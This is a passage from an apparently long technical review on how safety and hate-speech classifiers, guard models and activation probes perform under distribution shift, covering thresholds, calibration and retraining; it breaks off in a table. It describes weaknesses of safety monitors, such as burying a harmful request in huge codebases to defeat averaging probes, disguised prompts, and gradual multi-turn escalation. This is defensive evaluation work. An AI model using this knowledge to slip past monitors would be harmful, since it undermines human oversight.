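In another study in the review, even fastText, a shallow classifier, had F1 scores above 70 when researchers trained and tested it within a group of three similar datasets. Its scores were about 60 or less when the training or test dataset came from outside the group.

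*Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (2022) separates the effect of the pretrained word representation from that of the network on top of it. Across three datasets, representations from transformers such as BERT generally did better on new data than GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. But a convolutional network using GloVe vectors roughly matched a small version of BERT. In one comparison, changing the network on top of the small BERT barely changed the macro F1 score (0.61 versus 0.60).

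### Hatred of a different group

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, ran a more controlled test by changing only the group under attack. They built a separate collection of messages for each of ten targets, including women, Muslims and Arabs, Jews, and white people. In each collection, 30% of the messages were hateful, drawn equally from the same four datasets, so platform, labelling rules and the prevalence of hate stayed nearly constant. They then trained classifiers on one target and tested them on the others.

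The deep classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its F1 was often above 70 when the target was the same in training and testing, and below 40 when it was different. Logistic regression on single words showed a similar pattern and had trouble with the same changes of target, but its F1 was consistently at least 10 points lower.

DistilBERT transferred better between racial and religious hatred than from either to hatred based on gender or sexuality. This makes sense if people who attack Muslims, Arabs or Jews mix racial and religious insults.

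The drop may be somewhat exaggerated. Yoder and colleagues included some hateful messages twice to fill out the smaller collections. In their description, this step comes before the split into training and test data. If they worked in that order, some test messages had copies in the training data, which would inflate the scores for unchanged targets.

### A safety contest with unfamiliar text

PAN, a series of text-analysis contests, included a safety task in 2026. Entrants received a user's query and a reasoning trace, which is the text an AI model writes while working out its answer. They had to label the trace safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes several attempts by one entrant, who came third of seven.

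The test traces differed greatly from the training traces in format and language. The training traces were all in one language and averaged 40 to 56 steps and 8,000 to 12,000 characters. The test traces were in more than 15 languages and averaged five steps and 424 characters. The report doesn't show whether the people who wrote the queries also differed.

| Classifier | Macro F1 on validation data | Macro F1 on test data | Loss |
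|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned multilingual network | 0.834 | 0.448 | 0.386 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.793 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| Rule that looks for refusal phrases | 0.624 | 0.350 | 0.274 |
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 | 0.140 |

Logistic regression overtook the deep network on the test data, as the theory allows. But neither classifier beat a coin flip by enough for an operator to use it. A coin flip has a macro F1 of about 0.5 when half the cases are unsafe, and slightly less otherwise.

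Condrey concludes that validation scores were misleading and that the classifier with the best validation score, XLM-RoBERTa, had the worst test score. The table supports the first conclusion but not the second, because the refusal rule and the decision trees did worse than XLM-RoBERTa on the test. The two classifiers with the highest validation scores also had the two highest test scores, but in the opposite order. An operator could therefore have relied on the validation scores to discard the weakest candidates, but not to choose between the top two.

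Splitting the question in two worked much better, with a macro F1 of 0.640. Condrey asked Claude Sonnet, a general language model, whether each query was harmful, and used more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages to check whether the trace contained a refusal. The combined system labeled a trace safe if the query was harmless or the patterns found a refusal, and unsafe otherwise. Refusal patterns alone aren't enough because, when the model answers a question, they don't show whether the question was harmful.

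The language model doesn't explain the whole improvement. A group of five language models that judged the traces without this split scored 0.551. Adding more judgements from Claude Sonnet and from the group raised the combined system's score to 0.660. The winning team scored 0.75. Condrey gives no validation scores for the systems that used language models, so readers can't tell how much their scores fell on new data.

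#### Fire rate

Condrey explains many of the losses with a measure called the fire rate, the share of new cases on which a feature is active at all. For a keyword list, it is the share of new messages that contain at least one listed word. An operator can calculate it without labels.

The clearest examples come from a related PAN task, in which entrants had to tell human-written solutions from AI-written ones. All the training solutions were about mathematics, but 84% of the test solutions were about other subjects, mostly business. The last column gives the gap between the human and AI averages, in standard deviations.

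| Feature | Active in training | Active in test | Gap between classes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heading "Final Answer" | 93.6% | 0% | 2.12 |
| Opens with "The" | 70% | about 5% | 1.54 |
| An answer in a formatted box | 99% | 29.3% | 0.91 |
| How much the text shrinks when compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.41 |

The features that best separated the classes in training disappeared in the new data. Ordinary feature selection would have kept them, since it evaluates features only on the training population.

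A high fire rate doesn't show that a feature still works. Any text can be compressed, so the compression feature is active on every message, even if it no longer helps predict the label. When Condrey added seven vocabulary measures of this kind to the decision trees, macro F1 rose by 0.172 on validation data but only 0.009 on the test. The fire rate is also uninformative for a probe, because every message produces activations. The fire rate is most useful for showing that a word or pattern has stopped appearing, as with the keyword list that never matched romanised Hindi.

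### General language models against specialised detectors

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared ready-made safety products with general language models. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, plus more than 5,000 disguised versions. They gave six general models a short instruction to print 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the benchmark score, the share of harmless prompts passed counts for half, and the shares of plain and disguised harmful prompts caught count for a quarter each.

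| System | Type | BELLS score | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | general | 0.926 | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general | 0.890 | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | general | 0.825 | 10.6% |
| NeMo | specialised, runs on GPT-3.5 | 0.820 | 18.9% |
| Lakera | specialised | 0.810 | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | specialised | 0.700 | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | specialised | 0.646 | 0.6% |

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised systems, but the gap between the lowest general model and the best specialised system is far smaller than the margins of error. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard scored low because they focus on detecting disguised prompts and let almost every plainly worded harmful request through, so their scores are little evidence of how size or training affects performance.

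Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion weights, is a fairer comparison because Meta built it to moderate content. Mariaccia and colleagues tested it only on the plain harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. Its average detection rate over the categories was 63%, compared with 75% to 86% for the general models. But it detected 47% of the requests for expert advice, while the general models detected between 3% and 30%. The general models presumably missed these requests because their instruction didn't define "harmful".

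GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it supplied the initial labels, which people then reviewed for the borderline and harmful prompts. The study has no "before" scores, because each developer trained its product on different data, so it shows which systems handled a broad set of requests best in early 2025 but can't show whose performance fell least. It also can't show how performance depends on the number of weights, because most of the products' sizes are secret.

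### Photographs and generated images

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from image generators. Some of the classifiers are linear probes on CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. On sexual images, four of the classifiers had these F1 scores:

| Classifier | Design | Training images | F1 on web images | F1 on generated images |
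|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | whole network trained from scratch | web | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| NSFW_Detector | linear probe on CLIP | web | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | linear probe on CLIP | generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | general model with instructions | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The probe trained on generated images did worse on web images, so generated images are not simply harder. Both probes' scores fell about twice as much as NudeNet's when the image source changed, but they were higher than NudeNet's on both kinds of image. CLIP's pretraining is the most likely reason. However, the three classifiers were trained on different images, so they differ in more than the number of trained weights.

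To find out what caused the errors, Qu and colleagues took unsafe web images that the classifiers had recognised and made them look like oil paintings or rearranged them into grids. Accuracy generally fell as the changes grew stronger, even though the content stayed the same. The test used only 17 original images, but the results suggest that style and layout caused some of the errors.

GPT-4V had the highest overall F1, at 0.71 on both web and generated images. On hateful images, however, its F1 was 0.423, against 0.533 for Q16, a classifier that compares CLIP's representation of an image with two learned reference points. GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images than Q16 (14% against 31%) but flagged far more of the safe ones (43% against 17%). Q16 may therefore have scored higher partly because its standard for what counts as hateful was stricter, and the human labellers agreed only moderately.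 Both classifiers' F1 fell by about 30 points from web to generated hateful images.

### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones, usually a harmful request placed among entire codebases. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe, which averages over all tokens, missed 13.7% of short harmful prompts and 99.1% of long ones. The averaging explains most of this increase. Suppose every token of a harmful request scores +3, every token of ordinary code scores −2, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A 100-token request followed by 50 tokens of code averages +1.3 and gets flagged. If 900,000 tokens of code follow it instead, the average is almost exactly −2 and the probe misses it. The probe can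 still score the request's tokens highly, but there are too few of them to bring the average above 0.

One fix keeps the trained weights and changes only how the probe combines the scores, taking a moving average along the prompt and using the highest value. Other versions replace the linear probe with an attention probe, a small network that learns which tokens to emphasise. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work applies this network to windows of ten tokens and uses the highest-scoring window.

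| | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Harmful conversations missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
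| Attention probe with windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The highest moving average finds the hidden requests but produces many more false positives, because a long text has many more passages that could score high by accident. The windowed attention probe avoids most of those false positives without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

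Long prompts also caused trouble for a full language model. Flash-Lite, the smallest Gemini model in the test, missed more than half of the long harmful prompts, and the larger Flash missed 6%. The conversations were a different problem. In these, a user begins with ordinary questions and gradually asks for something harmful. The training data did include such conversations, yet every probe in the table except the one with the moving average missed more than a quarter of the harmful ones. (The percentages imply that there were only about 61 harmless conversations, so small differences in the last column mean little.)

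The closest test to a change of users was one that changed the product. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary traffic from one Google service, then measured how often harmless coding prompts, some of them from another service, were wrongly flagged. The linear probe with averaging flagged 1.05% of these prompts, the windowed attention probe 0.7% and Flash 0.3%. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, those rates would mean 10,500, 7,000 and 3,000 wrong flags a day.

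Combining a probe with a language model may be better than using either alone. When the windowed probe sent its 8% most uncertain cases to Flash, the overall error was lower than Flash's own, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the reduction in compute.

### Wins on visible text and wins on frozen models

Some small classifiers won with only the visible text, and others won as probes on a frozen network.

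| Smaller classifier | Rival | What changed | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On visible text* | | | |
| Logistic regression on words (Condrey) | XLM-RoBERTa | length, format and language | 0.500 against 0.448 macro F1 |
| N-gram models and fastText (Yin and Zubiaga) | LSTM, BERT | dataset | ahead for some pairs of datasets, behind for most |
| Logistic regression on words (Yoder and colleagues) | DistilBERT | target of the hatred | behind by at least 10 points of F1 |
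| *On a frozen network* | | | |
| NSFW_Detector (Qu and colleagues) | NudeNet | web to generated images | 0.678 against 0.596 F1 |
| Windowed attention probe (Kramár and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | length, conversation and product | 2.6% against 3.7% weighted error |
| Windowed attention probe (Kramár and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | length, conversation and product | 2.6% against 2.0% weighted error |

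The cases where a simple text-only classifier beat a deep one are scattered, and in one of them the deep network did no better than guessing. None of the winners was a simple rule in the strict sense. The refusal rule, which has no trained weights, scored lowest in the PAN table, and the keyword list that Sabadin and colleagues tested did no better than chance in any of eleven languages.

Simple probes on frozen networks win more consistently, but their success depends on what the large network learned before anyone trained the probe. These results support reusing a strong pretrained model, but they don't support using a word list. The smallest probe isn't always best, either. Fomin's linear probe ranked prompts from unseen datasets better than a two-layer network did, but in Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, attention probes did better overall than linear ones. The inputs in that work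 varied enormously in length, a difficulty that more complex probes could help with.

### The five conditions checked against the evidence

| Condition that should favour the simpler classifier | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Labels are few | untested on new populations; contradicted for word counts with about 1,800 labels |
| The training data contain shortcuts that the simpler classifier can't use | mixed |
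| Its cues occur in both populations and mean the same thing | supported as a requirement, not as a reason to expect a win |
| The harm is visible in those cues | supported as a requirement, not as a reason to expect a win |
| For a probe, the frozen features cover the new users | supported for images, untested for new groups of people |

None of the studies trained simple and deep classifiers on steadily larger samples and tested them on a new population. Yoder and colleagues come closest, because their collections differ in size. The smallest had 1,816 training messages, about 545 of them hateful, and DistilBERT still beat logistic regression. A pretrained network may therefore need fewer labels than its millions of weights suggest. A classifier based on word counts could still do better with only 50 or 100 labels.

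The evidence on shortcuts is harder to interpret. Logistic regression's small lead in the PAN safety task is consistent with XLM-RoBERTa having learned more of them, but nobody identified the cues that either classifier used. The task of spotting AI-written solutions is a more direct test. Condrey's first decision trees had a macro F1 of 0.97 on validation data and 0.69 on test data. Removing the features that had disappeared, before adding the vocabulary measures, apparently left scores of about 0.71 and 0.68 (calculated from the final scores and the reported gains). Without the shortcuts, the validation score was much closer to the test score, but the classifier was no better on new data. The remaining features were weak, unlike in the invented case of two cues.

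Shared cues matter a great deal, since fastText did well only between similar datasets, but they also help deep networks. When Yoder and colleagues kept the target of the insults the same, both classifiers had presumably seen the insulting words in training, and DistilBERT still did better. An operator can rule out a word list if its fire rate is low, but a high fire rate isn't enough reason to choose it.

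Both deep and simple classifiers also did better when the harm was more visible. General labels such as "offensive" transferred better than hate speech labels, and the image classifiers in UnsafeBench detected sexual content much better than hate. In the PAN task, the refusal patterns became useful only after a language model had judged the query, because it is impossible to tell from a refusal alone whether the query was harmful. A simple rule may work best as one part of a system, on a question that can be answered from the visible words.

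The condition for probes has the best support, mostly from Kumar and colleagues' image tests comparing probes with fine-tuned networks. The UnsafeBench probes scored higher than a network trained from scratch, but Qu and colleagues didn't compare them with a fine-tuned CLIP. The Gemini results concern new lengths, conversations and products. None of these studies trained a probe and a fine-tuned copy of the same language model on one population's messages and tested both on another population's.

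## Setting the threshold for the new population

With any classifier, a threshold that works for the old users can fail for the new ones, even if the classifier ranks both groups' messages equally well.

Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful ones follow the same curve moved up by 3.6 standard deviations. At one threshold, the classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones, and the AUC is 0.995. Now suppose every message from the new users scores 0.27 standard deviations higher, perhaps because of how they spell. The AUC is still 0.995, but at the same threshold the classifier now flags 2% of harmless messages.

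*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured larger errors of this kind. The researchers trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, then used 200 harmless instructions from Dolly to set its threshold so that it would flag 5% of such instructions. On real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat, the probe flagged 12% to 20%, depending on which of four language models supplied the activations. With only 200 Dolly prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but no higher.

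The probe had trained on other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low for real users. This explains only part of the problem, because a detector that only measures how predictable the text is, and was not trained on Dolly, still flagged 12% to 17% of harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the probe's threshold on a separate part of ToxicChat instead, the probe flagged about 3% to 5% of harmless prompts. Because this threshold was higher, it also caught fewer malicious prompts.

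Guard models have the same problem when developers use one threshold everywhere. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tests its guard model with a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies on every benchmark, including the multilingual ones. *Safety Reconstructed* uses 0.5 throughout, on the grounds that operators often don't know the prevalence they would need to choose a better value. In its tests, the smallest ShieldGemma model ranked one set of chatbot replies well, with an average precision of 91 out of 100, but its F1 at 0.5 was only 26. If nearly all its flags were correct, it missed about 85% of the harmful replies.

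### Why precision falls when harm is rare

Take the classifier that catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones, and apply it to 100,000 messages from each of two populations:

| | 5% of messages harmful | 0.1% of messages harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 950 | 999 |
| All flags | 5,450 | 1,089 |
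| Precision | 82.6% | 8.3% |

In the second column, eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a random message is harmful, multiplied by the share of harmful messages caught and divided by the false-positive rate. Here the multiplier is 90, so odds of 1 to 19 become 90 to 19, and 1 to 999 become 90 to 999.

Raising the threshold can restore precision, but it makes the classifier miss many harmful messages. In the bell-curve example, a classifier with its threshold raised enough to bring precision back to 82.6% at the lower prevalence would catch only about 45% of the harmful messages.

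Classifiers for rare harms need false-positive rates far below 1%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report a trial of Anthropic's two-stage system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for an earlier version. Only some of those flags were wrong, so the false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, so the low final rate depended on the second stage.

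### Correcting a score for the new prevalence

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses Bayes' theorem to derive the constant that corrects a score's odds when only the prevalence has changed. With two classes, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

where π₁ is the old prevalence and π₂ the new one. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9. When prevalence falls from 5% to 0.1%, the multiplier is (1/999) ÷ (1/19), or about 0.019. The new odds are 0.17, so the corrected score is about 0.15.

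The correction doesn't change the ranking of messages, but it lets the operator work out where to set the threshold. Suppose a wrong flag counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of c. For a message with probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is 1 − p if it is flagged and c × p if it passes. These are equal at p = 1/(1 + c), the threshold that *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) recommends. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 0.20. The message that scored 0.90 should then pass, because its corrected score is 0.15. Equivalently, the operator could leave the scores uncorrected and raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.93.

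The correction assumes that the old scores were calibrated, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident. Correcting for prevalence doesn't remove that error, because an error in the log-odds stays the same size, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains. If only 75% of the messages scoring 0.90 were harmful, the old odds were three times too high (9 instead of 3), and the new odds are too. The correct new score would be 0.05 instead of 0.15.

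### Estimating the new prevalence

The correction also requires the new prevalence, which Lipton and colleagues' formula estimates from the flagged share, q:

prevalence = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful messages the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages it flags. In the example, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 1%. The classifier flags 1.089% of the new users' messages, so the estimated share of harmful messages is (1.089 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.1%, which is correct.

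But suppose the new users' spelling has raised the false-positive rate to 2%, and the operator doesn't know. The classifier now flags about 2.09% of messages. The formula still uses the old rate of 1%, so its prevalence estimate is about 1.2%, twelve times too high. This error carries over into the score correction, which changes a score of 0.90 to 0.68 instead of 0.15. If the false-positive rate had dropped to 0.5%, the estimated prevalence would be negative.

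Measuring the false-positive rate on the new users gives a poor estimate of prevalence. Even with 5,000 harmless messages, the estimate's standard error is twice the prevalence itself. Labeling 1,000 of the flagged messages works better. About 43 would be harmful, which gives a precision of 4.3%, and the prevalence is then q × precision/TPR, or 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points. This method doesn't use the false-positive rate, but it still needs the TPR, the share of harmful messages caught. If that is really 60% instead of 90%, the estimate is only a third too low.

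#### What stays the same between populations

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, compared two assumptions that let researchers reuse old labels. The first is that harmful and harmless messages each keep the same distribution of scores, as the formula above requires. The second is that a given score keeps the same probability of harm. Making the wrong assumption causes less error when the classifier is better. In one simulation, the first assumption was true and prevalence rose from 20% to 60%. Researchers who wrongly made the second would estimate 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. In another simulation, the second assumption was true and prevalence was 33%, but applying the first with a weak classifier gave an estimate of 98%.

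They then used Perspective API scores to estimate how common toxic comments were in discussions of news on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in 2022. Crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments from each platform. Fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic on every platform, though the share was higher on YouTube than on the other two. For late 2022, toxic comments were estimated to be more common on Twitter than on Reddit under one assumption, but less common under the other. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did.

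A supplier can also change what a score means. In May 2022, Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores, so an operator who kept the old threshold would have immediately flagged fewer comments. Wu and Resnick conclude that anyone estimating prevalence with a classifier trained on other data should collect some human labels.

### How well calibrated moderation models are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the first broad study of calibration in guard models, tested nine models on 12 benchmarks and found large errors. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). On the prompts examined in detail, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence.

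For a new population, how much calibration error varies between datasets matters more than the average. WildGuard's calibration error was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, and Llama Guard 3's ranged from 7.6% to 33.4%. An operator who checks calibration on one dataset therefore learns little about calibration on another.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general language models with four guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six general models were overconfident. The guard models were better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.13 on datasets that didn't overlap with their training data, against 0.205 for the general models. But a well-calibrated model could still miss many harmful items. Of the five general models Hu ranked, OLMo-2 had the lowest calibration error and the highest miss rate, 54%.

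Hu also tested a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a single number, T. The best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2 to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. With T = 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision at a threshold of 0.5, since no score crosses 0.5.

An operator would probably see smaller gains on new users, because Hu fitted T on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half. The scores are also calibrated for a population where half of all messages are harmful. If only 0.1% of messages are harmful, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.90 from such a test corresponds to about a 0.9% probability that the message is harmful.

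Prevalence also affects which model looks best. Hu adds up wrong flags and misses, weighted by severity, and finds that OLMo-2 is best when harm is rare and Qwen2.5 32B is best in most other conditions. If 5% of 100,000 messages are harmful and both kinds of error count equally, Hu's error rates imply about 12,000 errors for OLMo-2 and 18,100 for Qwen. But flagging nothing would produce only 5,000. OLMo-2 makes fewer errors here mainly because it flags fewer messages, so an operator should reset each model's threshold before choosing between them.

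Some models don't provide the probabilities that this requires. *UniGuard* (2026) couldn't calculate calibration errors for proprietary models because their interfaces hide these probabilities. An operator can instead ask such a model to state its confidence from 1 to 10. In Hu's tests, stated confidence was better calibrated than the internal probabilities for all six models, but it was a worse guide to which answers were likely to be wrong.

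#### Setting the threshold from harmless messages

An operator can set a threshold without estimating probabilities by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate. To flag 1% of harmless messages, the operator scores a sample of them and sets the threshold at the score that only the top 1% exceed. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, Cisco, 2026) extends this idea to the whole range of scores, so that a given score keeps the same false-positive rate after a developer retrains the model. In the paper's test, false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% were within 2.3% of their stated values, so a stated 1% was between about 0.98% and 1.02%. The test data came from the same source as the calibration data, so the result doesn't show whether the rates would hold for new users.

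The sample of harmless messages has to be large because the threshold's position depends on only the few that score above it. If the target is to flag 1% of harmless messages, a sample of 200 has two above the threshold. A sample of 10,000 has about 100, and the actual rate will typically be between 0.9% and 1.1%.

When harm is very rare, the operator needs almost no labels to set the threshold for a target false-positive rate. If the threshold flags 1% of a random sample of the new users' messages, the false-positive rate can't be much above 1%, because most messages are harmless. The method fails if harm is common. If 5% of messages are harmful, even a good classifier that flags only 1% of messages would miss at least four fifths of the harmful ones.

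### One threshold or one for each group

Suppose two communities use the same service. In community A, 5% of messages are harmful, and in community B, 0.1% are. The classifier separates harmful from harmless equally well in both, as in the bell-curve example, and a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag. The operator could flag every message with at least a 20% probability of harm, or could give both communities the same error rates. Per 100,000 messages, the results are:

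| | A: wrong flags | A: misses | B: wrong flags | B: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 20% probability of harm | 1,205 | 425 of 5,000 | 43 | 39 of 100 |
| Same error rates in both | 950 | 500 of 5,000 | 999 | 10 of 100 |

Bakalar and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, argue for the first policy. It does less total harm in both communities, and much less in B (199 against 1,039, counting each miss as four false alarms). Their example is a doctor who treats every patient with more than a 20% chance of cancer. The cancer is less common in men, and the doctor misses 43% of men's cancers and 22% of women's. To narrow the gap, the doctor could also treat the men with a 16% chance. This would catch two more cancers but give ten healthy men chemotherapy, which does more harm than good if missing a cancer is only four times as bad as treating a healthy man.

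They also object that equalising error rates requires the operator to be more lenient with the group that posts more bullying, as if bullying mattered less when it came from that group. False-positive rates also depend on irrelevant messages. If one group sends thousands of birthday greetings that no classifier would flag, its false-positive rate falls, even though the classifier treats its members' borderline posts no better.

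The case for equal error rates starts with who the errors hurt. Both kinds of mistake hurt the doctor's patients, but in moderation the two kinds hurt different people. Under the first policy, the classifier misses 39% of the harmful messages in B and 8.5% in A. Someone abused in B might reasonably object to getting less protection because abuse is rare there. In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024) treat consistent accuracy across groups as a fairness goal for systems that identify which groups a post is about.

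A common probability threshold can also hide a classifier's failure on one group. Suppose the classifier can't tell abusive messages from harmless ones in some dialect, and gives every message in it a score of 0.1%, the true prevalence of abuse there. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, and the 20% threshold is the same for every dialect, but the classifier misses all the abuse in this one. Comparing miss rates across dialects would reveal the failure.

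Bakalar and colleagues accept different probability thresholds for different groups when the consequences of errors actually differ, for example if abuse of one group more often leads to violence. They want people to make that decision openly instead of letting it follow from a formula.

Applying the same probability threshold to every group can require different score thresholds. A Perspective score of 0.5 meant a higher chance of toxicity on YouTube than on Reddit, and in Kim and colleagues' tests, African American English seemed to raise all of one filter's scores. Using the same score threshold for everyone would then hold some groups to a stricter standard. To check for this, an operator can label messages that score close to the threshold in each group and compare the shares that are harmful. But if labellers wrongly call harmless tweets in a dialect offensive, as Sap and colleagues'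 experiment suggests they sometimes do, the shares can match even though the classifier treats the dialect's speakers more harshly.

Setting separate thresholds also requires knowing which group each user belongs to. Platforms often know a user's age and gender but rarely record race, religion or sexual orientation, and Bakalar and colleagues lacked the data to study some groups at Facebook. Inferring these traits raises privacy concerns and adds errors. Language, country and product are much easier to observe, so separate thresholds for those are more practical.

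## Adapting the classifier to new users and monitoring it

Moving the threshold doesn't change how a classifier ranks messages, so if many of the new users' harmless messages score above their harmful ones, the developer has to retrain at least part of the classifier. The remedies below are listed from least to most demanding, and the label counts are rough figures from the studies in this section and the previous one.

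| Remedy | What changes | Labels from the new users | Shift it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | one number | none to about a thousand | prevalence shift, or scores that are all too high or too low |
| Retrain the last layer | a few thousand weights | several hundred | concept or covariate shift, if the network already distinguishes the messages in question |
| Train a small classifier on a general model's frozen embeddings | up to about a million weights | about 26,000 in the main example | the same, plus local vocabulary that the general model knows and the old classifier doesn't |
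| Fine-tune the network | up to all the weights | a few hundred if it already does a similar task, otherwise thousands | missing support, including language that the network represents badly |

(An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a whole text.)

### Retraining the last layer

Sandoval and Topcu tested Regime-Conditional Verification, which is close to adding a new last layer. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains two linear probes on its final activations. One probe estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimate is above one half, the system reverses the verdict.

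The method raised agreement with a written policy for all three classifiers tested, on both datasets of prompts and replies. GPT-5-Nano used the policy to supply the correct labels. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, agreement rose from 86.4% to 92.6%. The probes caught 70% of the harmful items that the classifier had passed, but the share of harmless items flagged rose from 4.9% to 8.0%.

Changing the threshold would have achieved less. Probes that could use only the classifier's score caught fewer of the missed items in every comparison, by 9 to 49 percentage points, so the final activations evidently contain information that the score leaves out. Retraining also helped when the policy changed. Two of the classifiers had never learned to flag a reply that only agrees to help with a harmful request. On one dataset, the probes raised recall on such replies to within two points of recall on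 the harms those classifiers were trained to flag.

But the probes learned to apply the policy as GPT-5-Nano did, including its mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the same verdicts against human labels, agreement rose in three of the six combinations, fell in two and changed little in one.

To find out how many labels a later update needs, they held ten categories of harm out of training and added them to Llama Guard 3's traffic one at a time, in 100 trials. After each alarm, they retrained the probes on 300 new labels and tested them on another 300. If the result wasn't good enough, they added up to three more batches of training labels. The update passed in 79 trials and used a median of 600 labels. Passing only required performance to be within five points of its original level, though. Recall improved in just 44 of the 79, and many of the other 35 updates were probably unnecessary.

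More labels can't improve a classifier's last layer if the network's activations lack the relevant information. In one trial, the probes did not improve even with 3,720 labels. Fine-tuning the classifier on 480 of those labels raised its recall by about six points. In four of five runs, the fine-tuned classifier flagged too many harmless items until the researchers refitted the probes with 300 more labels. The researchers tried this in only one trial, but the result suggests that an operator should stop buying labels for the last layer once recall stops improving.

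### LionGuard 2

Singapore's government built its own classifier because Singaporeans often write in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which now runs on an internal government platform. The classifier sends each message to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, which converts it to 3,072 numbers, and passes these to a small network with about 850,000 trained weights. The network takes up 3.2 megabytes, and the developers can retrain it in under two minutes without a graphics processor.

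The training set has 26,207 texts. Of these, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 are comments that GPT-4o-mini rewrote as chatbot requests, and 3,776 come from public English datasets. Hand-labelling would have been slow, so the developers compared six language models with six human annotators and labelled the texts with the three models that agreed most with the annotators. They discarded any text on which the three models disagreed.

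The local comments contributed most to performance. With the same design, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, training on public English data alone gave 45.3, and training on both gave 81.5. Part of the gap between the first two scores may come from quantity, since the final training set has more than five times as many local comments as public English texts.

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with its predecessor and six systems from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Each cell gives LionGuard 2's F1 score, followed by the best score among the other systems.

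| Benchmark | Singlish | Malay | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
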